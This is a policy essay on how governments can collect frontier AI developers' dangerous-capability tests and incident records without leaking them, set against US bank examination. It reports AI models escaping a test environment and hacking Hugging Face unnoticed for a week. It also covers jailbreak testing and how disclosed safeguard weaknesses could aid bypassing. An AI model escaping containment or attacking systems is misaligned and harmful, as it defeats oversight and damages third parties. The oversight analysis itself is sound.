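# How governments can receive sensitive AI capability and risk information without leaking it

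## What governments want to know and how it can escape

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities and record what goes wrong with them. Governments want this information because a model that can break into computer networks affects public security, whoever owns it. But some of it would help attackers, competitors or plaintiffs if it leaked. Bank supervisors have faced a similar problem for well over a century. They obtain candid internal information from private firms and keep most of it secret.

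OpenAI met the problem in August 2026 with an unreleased model called Astra. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in the model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and said that it would test the model with government agencies. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan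 to delay the release.

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the administration had reviewed Astra. The process was voluntary, he added, "but we of course did it." Officials reviewed the model before its public release on September 3, which OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026).

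### What the company knows and outsiders do not

The usual way to find this out is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a weapon. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs one called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

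OpenAI held much more information about Astra than a test score. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI then built a private version of the test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. On September 1, OpenAI was still reporting them to the software's maintainers. The transcripts of those runs, step-by-step records of what the model wrote and did, would presumably have shown a reader how to attack unpatched software.

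Governments also need to know how test scores were produced. The security firm Irregular tested Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, with no Elite challenge solved. An official can conclude little from the model doing better on Hard than on Medium without knowing how Irregular sorted the challenges.

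A developer also knows where its safeguards fail. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its own refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker would most like to see the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse.

Governments also want logs of incidents, which are events in which an AI system caused harm, escaped its limits or nearly did so. An incident report notifies an authority of such an event. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the company learned of the hack a week after it happened.

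A government could work out only part of this by itself. Before release, it has no model to test unless the developer provides one. After release, it has the public version, but OpenAI's published exploit results for Astra came from a special access tier, not the default settings. Results can also differ between checkpoints, which are saved states of the same model. When AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and beat a second network that no model had beaten before. Some evidence may no longer exist. According to Fortune, an unreleased model played a key part in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI has since deactivated it. Mulani and Whittlestone argued in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, an early plan for a pilot scheme, that direct access to a model could not replace reports from its developer.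 Such reports contain things "one cannot learn simply by using a model", and they are likely to cover tests that officials lack the expertise to run.

### Who receives the information

In the United States, developers share models with the federal government voluntarily. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, lets developers give the government 30 days with a new model before its release to selected partners. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, has a key role in the testing. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director wants access to "all" models but did not say which companies take part.

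The EU's AI Office has legal powers instead, which it has been able to enforce since August 2, as European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) records. It can demand information from developers. If the answers are insufficient it can evaluate a model itself, with access that may extend to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

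| Recipient, December 2026 | What reaches it | Choice or duty |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), US Commerce Department | Major new models, for testing under agreements with developers | Choice |
| NSA | Pre-release models, for classified tests of cyber ability | Choice |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models to test, and safeguards such as those of OpenAI against biological misuse | Choice |
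| EU AI Office | Technical documents, replies to formal requests, whistleblowers' reports | Mostly duty |
| California | Incident reports from large frontier developers | Duty |
| New York | Nothing yet under its reporting law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Duty from 2027 |

### Why banks are a useful comparison

A bank supervisor is a public authority that continuously oversees how a bank runs its business and can press for changes before anything goes wrong. Its main tool is the examination, an inspection of the bank's records, systems and staff that ends in a non-public report. Most of the bodies in the table, by contrast, see a model or a document but little of the firm behind it.

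Banks and frontier AI developers are both private firms whose failures can harm other people. A failing bank can hurt its depositors and other banks, much as a misbehaving model can damage the networks of organizations that never dealt with its developer. The closer similarity is that sensitive information about either kind of firm can do harm if it leaks. A bank lends out its depositors' money for years but promises to repay it on demand. If an examiner's doubts leak, each depositor has a reason to withdraw before the others do, and the bank must sell assets quickly and at a loss. Such a run can cause even a sound bank to fail, so supervisors often have to keep their concerns from the people with the most at stake.

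US bank supervisors have a large body of rules for handling confidential information. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory and Confidential Information (Treatment and Communication)*, an index of its own rules and guidance, lists procedures for protecting business secrets and for the limited release of confidential supervisory information, which is roughly whatever a supervisor creates or obtains in overseeing a bank. It also lists guidance on outside experts, foreign authorities and the nondisclosure of examiners' ratings.

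The comparison with banking holds only in part, because a leaked attack method does harm whether or not people believe it. Deposit insurance or an emergency loan can stop the panic that a rumor about a bank causes, but nobody can recall an attack method once it is out. The remedy is to repair the software, and for knowledge about making weapons there may be no such repair.

### Four routes to damage

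Information that a company gives a government can cause harm in four ways: it can be disclosed under compulsion, shared with others, leaked, or used against the company.

Forced disclosure happens when a court, or a member of the public using a records law, compels an agency to release information it holds. On September 1, 2026, for example, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). It sought the White House's unpublished framework for testing AI models, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld all of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump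 Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government did so despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

That suit is about the government's own rules, and so far it has not forced any disclosure. Other litigants have more reason to want a company's test results. Four nonprofits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to freeze frontier development (Nagle 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). Plaintiffs like these could request test results from agencies that hold copies, as well as from the companies.

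An agency can also lawfully pass information to another agency, a foreign government, a contractor or a company. This sharing is often why the agency collects the information, since a warning about a flaw helps a power company only if the company receives it. But the developer may not know where its material ends up. Under the executive order, the Treasury, the NSA and other agencies are to run a clearinghouse for AI-related vulnerabilities and threats. Axios reported that when officials briefed selected companies on the testing framework in August, the companies still did not know who would review their models or have access to them.

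Information can leak without any legal authority for its release if a hacker breaks in or an official improperly hands it over. The Congressional Research Service warned that concentrating model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers, though it cited no actual breach. Mulani and Whittlestone thought that a small government unit with strong security would be unlikely to leak, but their proposed unit had only a policy manager and two subject experts, while the American order involves more than half a dozen agencies and offices.

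Finally, the government may use the information against the company that provided it. The closest current example is in Brussels. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about hacks by their models before the incidents became public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One official said on July 31 that a more formal follow-up was possible. In October the AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information. It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could end in fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission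 says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

Both companies made the incidents public themselves, so the Commission would have learned of them anyway. This sequence of events therefore doesn't show that the Commission is punishing candor. But another developer watching it may well volunteer less information, which would be a loss even if that developer has misread the Commission's motives.

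An American example is less clear. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, and the company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable them for every customer to comply. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted, so outsiders could not check whether it was based on anything Anthropic had shared.

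### Three kinds of sensitivity

How much each of these routes matters depends on what information leaks through it. The most familiar kind is commercial secrets, such as a model's design, its training data, and the amount and type of computing hardware behind it. Leaking them harms the developer and benefits its rivals. Because the loss is the developer's own, it can consent to disclosure, and strict limits on who may read the material and for what purpose solve most of the problem. Many of these secrets also lose their value as newer models appear.

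When knowledge that helps attackers gets out, it can harm people outside the company that supplied it, so OpenAI's consent would not have made it safe to publish the two flaws that Astra discovered. Such material needs strong security and few readers. Complete secrecy would also be a mistake, because the software's maintainers need to know about the flaws quickly. Once users have installed the fix for a software flaw, most of the need for secrecy ends.

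Other facts merely embarrass the firm or the government, such as OpenAI not knowing about its own agents' hack for a week, or an agency failing to act on a warning. The public has its strongest claim to these facts, and officials are obviously tempted to label them security matters or trade secrets. A company sharing them can reasonably ask for some assurance about how the government will use them. Mulani and Whittlestone suggested specific assurances of this kind, and possibly protection from liability, because developers might otherwise avoid running tests that could reveal risks.

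A single document can contain all of this. A full report on the Hugging Face breach would probably describe OpenAI's training systems, how the agents got out, and the week that passed before the company noticed. Someone has to decide passage by passage what to keep secret, because classifying the whole report would hide the delay and publishing it all would reveal the escape method.

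## How bank examiners get candid information

Three federal agencies examine American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises many state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the state-chartered banks that belong to its system and the companies that own banks. Their methods are similar, and one examination of a national bank illustrates most of them.

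### One examination from start to finish

Bank examiners have the legal power to inspect a bank without its consent. Under the statute reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Section 21. Bank Examinations*, an examiner may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. If an affiliate of the bank refuses to cooperate, the OCC can fine the bank up to $5,000 a day, and the bank risks losing its charter. According to the Federal Reserve's *Access to Books and Records of Financial Institutions During Examinations and Inspections* (1997), its examiners may review every document on the premises. If a banker still refuses, the Federal Reserve can issue a subpoena and let a court settle the dispute.

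Before the visit, the lead examiner, called the examiner-in-charge, plans the work and sends the bank a request list. The OCC's *Community Bank Supervision*, a handbook for examiners of small banks, includes a standard letter for this purpose. Such lists typically cover loan records, board minutes, internal audits and written policies, but they can go well beyond routine paperwork. *Satisfying the Banking Regulators' "Right to Know" While Maintaining Confidentiality* (Lambrakopoulos, Baker and Flinn, 2017), written by lawyers who defend banks, uses the worked example of a routine examination in which the Federal Reserve asks for any written report that the board received in the past year.

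On site, examiners interview the people who run each of the bank's businesses and review a sample of files. A loan file holds the borrower's accounts, the value of the collateral and the payment history, so an examiner can judge whether the bank has graded the loan honestly. If the loan officer called the borrower healthy but the file shows three missed payments, the examiner learns that the officer's other statements may be unreliable too. If the first sample shows problems, examiners can take a larger one or check that the assets on the books exist.

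At the largest banks, this work goes on all year. Under the OCC's *Bank Supervision Process* (2018), the agency's central manual, every midsize and large bank has a full-time examiner-in-charge, who supervises it day to day with teams of examiners. "Large" generally means more than $50 billion in assets. Staff from one or more regulators may be in the building at all times, according to Lambrakopoulos and colleagues. The OCC periodically moves examiners-in-charge to other banks, partly to keep them objective.

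Senior OCC staff review the draft conclusions before the agency finalizes them. Examiners then hold an exit meeting with the bank's managers, who can point out factual errors or commit to fixing problems. The board of directors receives the written report and meets with examiners to discuss it. The directors sign the report, which makes it hard for them to say later that management hid the problem. An older OCC manual, *Examination Planning and Control*, also requires working papers that document the findings and let another examiner retrace the reasoning.

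The report includes a rating. FFIEC (2026), a notice from the council that sets common standards for the agencies, describes a scale from 1, the best, to 5. Examiners apply it to six components, whose initials spell CAMELS:

- **Capital adequacy:** whether the owners have enough money in the bank to absorb losses.
- **Asset quality:** whether borrowers are likely to repay.
- **Management:** how well the directors and executives control the bank's risks.
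- **Earnings:** whether profits are sufficient and likely to last.
- **Liquidity:** whether the bank can meet withdrawals.
- **Sensitivity to market risk:** how much a change in interest rates or prices would hurt.

Examiners also give each bank a composite rating from 1 to 5, based on judgment rather than an average. Ratings can affect a bank's mergers, new branches and exposure to enforcement (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CAMELS Reform Arrives*, 2026). Because the rating is confidential, a bad one puts pressure on the bank without frightening its depositors. The FFIEC reviewed academic studies and concluded that the ratings contain information not readily available from balance sheets or other public material. This is good evidence that examiners learn things outsiders do not, but it doesn't show whether they learn them from candid bankers or from the files.

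When examiners find a problem that a bank must correct, they issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) to the bank's board. The examiner-in-charge then checks what managers have done about it. For more serious problems, the agency can fine the bank or order it to stop a practice, and the FDIC can end its deposit insurance. Formal orders, unlike MRAs, are generally public. Under the examination statute, the OCC may also publish its report on a bank that has not followed its recommendations within 120 days, but it must first give the bank 90 days' notice.

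A 1991 law requires a full on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for small banks in good condition. The longer cycle originally applied to banks with up to $100 million in assets. In September 2026 the agencies raised the limit from $3 billion to $6 billion to carry out a new housing law, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026). Eligible banks must still be well capitalized and well managed, and examiners monitor them remotely between visits. According to Sanneh's *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* (2026), as many as 188 more banks may qualify. The OCC had already dropped, effective January 1, community-bank examination requirements set by its own policy rather than by law, according to American Banker's *Regulators reduce leverage ratio for community banks*.

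### What the law compels and what the relationship yields

Bank examiners can legally enter a bank, inspect its documents and question people under oath. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and falsifying a bank's books to deceive an examiner is punishable by up to 30. But no statute requires a banker to volunteer which loan she privately expects to fail, or to say which of 400 requested documents matters.

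Examiners' power over records also covers only what somebody has written down. Lambrakopoulos and colleagues observe that a bank's top lawyer may prefer to hear the results of an internal investigation orally, because a written report is hard to keep confidential if regulators or plaintiffs seek it. For especially sensitive material, they suggest that banks offer examiners an oral briefing or a summary instead. Even an examiner with unlimited access to the files may therefore not find the frankest account of a problem there.

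Examiners have to get the rest through conversation. A US appeals court, which Lambrakopoulos and colleagues quote, called bank supervision "relatively informal and more or less continuous" and reasoned that communication with the bank must be too. Repeated contact gives bankers a reason to be honest, because an examiner they mislead this year will return next year with more questions. Lambrakopoulos and colleagues, who are lawyers, warn that a regulator that senses a lack of cooperation may widen or intensify its review.

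The files also encourage candor, because a loan officer who knows that the examiner has the payment history gains little by giving a misleading answer. An honest admission usually leads to a private instruction to fix something, which is much easier to accept than a public penalty. Congress has further reduced the risk of disclosure by letting banks show supervisors legally privileged documents without giving up the privilege against anyone else.

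Trust explains only part of this candor. Even in a friendly conversation, both sides know that the examiner can demand the documents. An agency that held similar conversations without that access would have no good way to tell a frank answer from a polished one.

### When examiners know and do not act

Information is no use if the supervisor does little with it. After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had performed badly. Beim's 2009 report described examiners who deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own bosses. The search for internal consensus weakened their findings. One employee told him that a kind of capture, in which supervisors come to see things as the bank does, had set in within weeks of starting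 the job. Beim recommended hiring people willing to speak up and encouraging them to do so.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed's team at Goldman Sachs in 2011 as one of the new specialist examiners. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio program This American Life published parts of them in 2014. In one recording, the team's senior official called a Goldman deal with the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady." After the examiners had questioned Goldman about the deal, a colleague worried that pressing too hard might discourage the firm from disclosing such things.

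That remark exposes a weakness in the method. Goldman had told its supervisors about the deal, but the team had begun to worry that acting on what it heard might stop the flow of information. The easiest way to keep a firm talking is never to make it regret having talked, but that makes the information useless for supervision.

The New York Fed disputed Segarra's account. It had dismissed her in 2012, after she concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, but said the reason was her performance. Goldman said it did have such policies. A federal court threw out her lawsuit over the dismissal, and an appeals court upheld that decision. Dudley told senators in 2014 that a supervisor was less like a police officer than a fire warden, whose job is to keep the building from burning down. The Fed's defense has some merit, because a team has good reason to test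 one examiner's view before it becomes an official finding, and confidentiality keeps supervisors from pointing to problems they fixed quietly. The published excerpts were also a small selection from one team. However, Beim had heard similar complaints from inside the institution two years before Segarra arrived.

The euro area tries to prevent this closeness by how it staffs its supervisory teams. Since 2014 the European Central Bank has supervised each of the largest banks through a joint supervisory team, made up of its own staff and staff from national authorities. The team's coordinator generally comes from a different country than the bank and is replaced every few years. Separate teams carry out on-site inspections, so the people who deal with the bank every week are not the only ones to judge it. This arrangement requires more coordination among agencies and gives more people access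 to the bank's secrets.

### The 2026 limits on what examiners can demand

In late August 2026 the OCC and FDIC adopted a rule, effective November 2, that restricts how examiners can use what they find (OCC 2026). It defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", the legal ground for many enforcement actions, as conduct that departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. The conduct must also have materially harmed the bank's finances or be likely, if it continues, to harm them materially or to pose a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

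A matter requiring attention (MRA) requires a lower probability of harm than an unsafe or unsound practice does. Examiners must reasonably expect material financial harm under current or foreseeable conditions, or find an actual violation of banking law. The agencies intend to use MRAs only for the more substantial violations. Any lesser weakness becomes a "supervisory observation," which the bank is free to ignore. Examiners may not ask for a plan to fix the weakness or track whether the bank fixes it, and they may not turn an observation into an MRA merely because the bank has ignored it for years. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

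The rule does not change examiners' access to records. Supporters argued that examiners took up too much of banks' time with paperwork and other matters that had little bearing on solvency. They also argued that examiners made policy privately, one bank at a time, instead of through public rules. The OCC expects the change to save banks more than $100 million a year. The American Action Forum, a policy group, says the rule could make the treatment of banks more consistent but warns that little may change unless the culture among supervisors changes.

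Opponents answered that by the time harm is likely, it may be too late to prevent it. Some argued that weak procedures are an early sign of financial trouble, and others that banks would now neglect their controls to improve their results. The agencies replied that their experience did not support the claim about early signs, and that the new standard would still have let them act on the risks that brought down Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. But the OCC conceded in its cost analysis that a narrower standard for MRAs could delay the discovery of risks and, in extreme cases, lead to a bank's failure, though it judged this unlikely.

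The effect on candor is uncertain. A banker may speak more freely about a sloppy procedure if the remark cannot lead to an order, but she may also stop preparing serious answers to questions that have no consequences. A companion proposal on ratings adds to the concern about less serious answers. In May, the FFIEC proposed ending the special weight of the Management component in the composite rating and removing a bank's responsiveness to auditors and supervisors from the listed factors. Agency analysis suggested that Management had been the most influential component, and banks complained that it counted for too much. GoWest's *FFIEC proposes first major CAMELS overhaul in 30 years* reported that a state regulator on the council urged that ratings continue to reflect how banks manage cyber, technology and legal risks. The proposal was still pending when the OCC and FDIC published their rule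 in September.

### Bank-style supervision for AI developers

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes overseeing AI companies in much the same way. A legislature would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports on tests and safety measures. They could also read internal documents, interview employees at all levels and observe meetings, which would let them learn about abilities that a company had discovered but not announced. At first they might mainly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious danger, they could delay a release or, in an extreme case, revoke a license. Wills prefers this to detailed rules because the technology would soon make such rules outdated, and because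 officials who are unsure how large the risks are could learn first and intervene later.

The proposal fits with a separate argument in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) that frontier AI statutes should apply to large developers, not to particular models or uses. Bank examiners similarly have authority over "all the affairs of the bank." That breadth would matter for AI because a law limited to released products could have missed the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack.

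Wills expects companies to cooperate because candor can earn them lighter oversight. This works in banking because banks often need something from their supervisors, such as approval for a merger. No American statute requires a developer to get a license before training or releasing a model, so an AI supervisor would have little to grant or withhold until a legislature passed the prohibition Wills proposes. The cooperative relationship he describes would depend on that law and so could not replace it.

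Regulatory capture would probably be harder to prevent with AI companies than with banks. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills's work, singles out capture as a problem with this kind of regulation, and Wills points to the gap in pay and expertise between government and industry. The OCC and FDIC together supervise nearly 3,700 institutions, so examiners can compare many banks and rotate among them. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and an examiner who knew them well would be an obvious hire for them. In his full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills accepts that supervisors hold real power with sometimes limited oversight, but argues that they often use it effectively. The New York Fed's history is a reason to have someone outside the supervisory team review the team's work.

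A harder problem is that an AI examiner would have no settled standard to judge developers against. Bankers and their supervisors have had generations to work out what prudent lending looks like, while developers are still inventing their safety practices. The new American bank standard would be a poor model because it counts harm to the bank and the insurance fund, whereas the main concern with AI is harm to people outside the company. The agencies also say that speculative concerns about future harm should not support an MRA, and Wills acknowledges that many of the most serious AI risks are still speculative. Under such a standard, an AI examiner could order very few changes, even with the power to inspect almost everything.

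To copy what works in bank examination, an AI supervisor would first need a legal right to enter the company, question its staff and see records about unreleased models. It would also need the AI equivalent of the loan file, which for a hacking test means the full transcripts, the exact model version, the number of attempts and the tools the model could use. Without these, an examiner cannot tell whether the model lacks an ability or the test failed to bring it out. The developer would have to preserve this material, including copies of models it later retires.

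Reading such records requires people who can rerun a test and notice when it is badly designed. The OCC makes examiners pass its certification program before they may lead an examination unsupervised. An AI agency would have to build a similar program while competing with AI companies for the same engineers.

Those people would also need continual contact with the company. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first announcing its concern, so a supervisor who visited once a year could have missed the entire episode. Resident teams, like those at the largest banks, would suit AI better. A lead examiner who had followed a developer through several models would know which of its earlier assurances had held up. But examiners are rotated to protect their independence, so she would eventually leave and take much of that knowledge with her.

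## How governments obtain dangerous-capability results from AI companies

Governments get most of their information about an unreleased model's dangerous abilities from its developer, so officials first have to decide how much detail to ask for. More detail, from a one-word answer up to a full record of the tests, makes the developer's work easier to check but also makes a leak more damaging.

### One test at four levels of detail

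In an invented example, a developer tests an unreleased model on a simulated company network. The model succeeds in 8 of 20 separate attempts to take over the network without human help. Under the developer's safety policy, a success rate of 50% or more counts as dangerous and requires stricter security for the model.

The government could ask whether the model crossed the threshold. The developer answers no, because 8 out of 20 is only 40%. A "yes" would justify officials asking for a meeting or for the model itself, but after a "no" they cannot tell whether the model fell short by two successes or by ten, or whether the developer set the threshold too high. Outside testers already receive answers of this kind. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI assured METR, a nonprofit that evaluates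 AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Leaking such an answer would usually do little harm. OpenAI, for example, announced publicly that Astra had crossed its threshold.

If the developer also gives the score and the number of attempts, officials can work out how uncertain the result is. With 20 attempts, 8 successes are consistent with a true success rate of about 22% to 61%, at 95% confidence. The model may still be over the threshold, so officials could ask for more attempts or start preparing the people who defend real networks. But this range accounts only for chance, so if the test was too short or kept breaking down, more attempts would narrow the range without correcting the error. A leaked score would show competitors how far the developer had got. It could also point malicious actors toward abilities they had not thought worth pursuing, as Thurnherr (2025)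 warns in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*.

Officials could also ask how the developer designed the test and how hard it tried to draw out the model's ability (elicitation). Suppose the developer explains that it stopped each attempt after two hours and left the model's usual safeguards on. A thief with a copy of the model would face neither limit, so officials should treat 40% as a minimum and ask for a longer test without the safeguards. They still have only the developer's description and do not know why 12 attempts failed. A leak would also do more harm, because a detailed account of how testers brought out a dangerous ability can help someone else do the same.

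Finally, the developer could hand over the transcripts or give officials access to the model. In this example, the transcripts show that the simulated network crashed during 5 of the 12 failed attempts. Excluding those five, the model succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts, or 53%, which is over the threshold. The plausible range still runs from about 30% to 75%, so officials have not shown that the model is dangerous. But they have good reason to want the test repeated, and with access to the model they could repeat it themselves. A leak here would do the most harm. The successful transcripts describe working attacks step by step, and a leaked copy of the model without its safeguards would be even worse.

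How much information a government needs depends on what it has to decide. An agency may need only a test score to warn hospitals that attacks are about to get easier. It needs to read at least a sample of the transcripts to decide whether it can rely on a developer's testing at all.

### Access levels and sharing tiers

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside testers. Their proposal is meant for the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers who sign the code agree to give testers "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define "appropriate".

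| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Questions and answers, including with safeguards off | Also further training on the tester's own data, and the probabilities behind each word of an answer | Also the model's internal calculations |
| The developer's own tests | Assertions about the results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

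Mulani and Whittlestone argue that access to a model cannot replace the developer's own reports. According to Charnock and colleagues, reports cannot replace access either, because some hidden flaws are very hard to find by asking a model questions, however much documentation comes with it.

They think developers could offer Level 2 now, with existing legal and technical protections. The risk is that a tester who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. Level 3 was still experimental in January 2026, and no outside tester had tried such methods on a closed commercial model.

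Testers have often had too little time even for Level 1. AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing group, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, testers can usually find obvious problems but can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. In the invented example, a team on that schedule might have noticed the five crashes but had no time to repeat the attempts.

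Officials also have to consider where a result may go after they receive it. Thurnherr sorted the information that AISI and its American counterpart might share with similar institutes abroad by asking whether it could contain company secrets and whether a leak could speed up AI development or threaten national security. If the answer to both is no, the institutes should share the information by default. These "No Brainers" include testing standards, testing software and definitions of an AI incident. Unclear cases, such as detailed test methods and forecasts of what models will soon be able to do, fall into a "Gray Area" where the institutes decide case by case. "High Trust" information, such as access to unreleased models, should not go to the whole network of institutes, though an institute might still share it with a close ally.

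Under this scheme, the 40% score in the example would be High Trust before the model's release and in the Gray Area afterward. The change makes sense for commercial secrets, because a release reveals much of what a competitor wants to know. It works less well for attack methods, because a transcript showing how to break into a common type of network is as useful to an attacker after the release as before it. Thurnherr accepts that the categories are broad and that the level of detail matters.

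The scheme also assumes that the institutes depend on companies' goodwill. Thurnherr writes that developers may withhold information if the institutes share too much, and that an institute without legal powers may not even know what to ask for.

### CAISI's agreements

In the United States, the main civilian route is a set of agreements between individual developers and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Those two agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. They did not provide for public transparency about the tests, the Congressional Research Service notes, and they did not cover other frontier developers.

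On May 5, 2026, CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not say how many evaluations were finished before the model's release, so the total doesn't show how often the government had results in time to influence a release.

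Developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or no safeguards. A model with its usual safeguards may refuse to attack a network that it could break into, and a tester who counts the refusal as a failure will underestimate the danger. Refusals will not stop criminals who get around the safeguards or steal the model.

According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have also told CAISI and AISI how their safeguards are designed, what weaknesses they are known to have, and what scores their filters gave to particular requests. Testers could then look for gaps much more efficiently than by guessing. But a list of known weaknesses is close to a set of instructions for getting past the safeguards.

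A developer that signs an agreement with CAISI may also be dealing with many other agencies. NIST says evaluators from other agencies can take part in the testing and that they regularly give feedback through a task force of national security experts. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities. NIST's announcement mentions "information-sharing" but no right to see the developer's own test records. If a company found something alarming in its own tests and CAISI's testers missed it, CAISI might never hear about it.

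NIST's web page for CAISI now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, after President Trump told agencies in September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to the page, the unit will lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. An executive order has put other agencies in charge of the classified cyber tests.

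### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary scheme based on it.

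Clause (a) covers the classified test and the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate," so a company isn't guaranteed to learn how its own model performed.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the order gives the NSA too much unchecked authority. As the federation reads it, the agency can both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Keeping the test questions secret prevents developers from training their models to do well or badly on them, but it also prevents anyone outside the government from noticing faults in the test, such as a simulated network that keeps crashing. The federation proposes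 using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. This would provide a second opinion while preserving secrecy, though it would use up some of a short testing period.

Under the scheme, clause (b) allows developers to ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. It gives officials no way to require that assessment, so a model may never be assessed if its developer doesn't ask.

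If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", the organizations that get to use it early. Thirty days contains about 21 business days, so an American evaluation that uses all the available time would only just meet the EU code's minimum of 20 business days for most tests.

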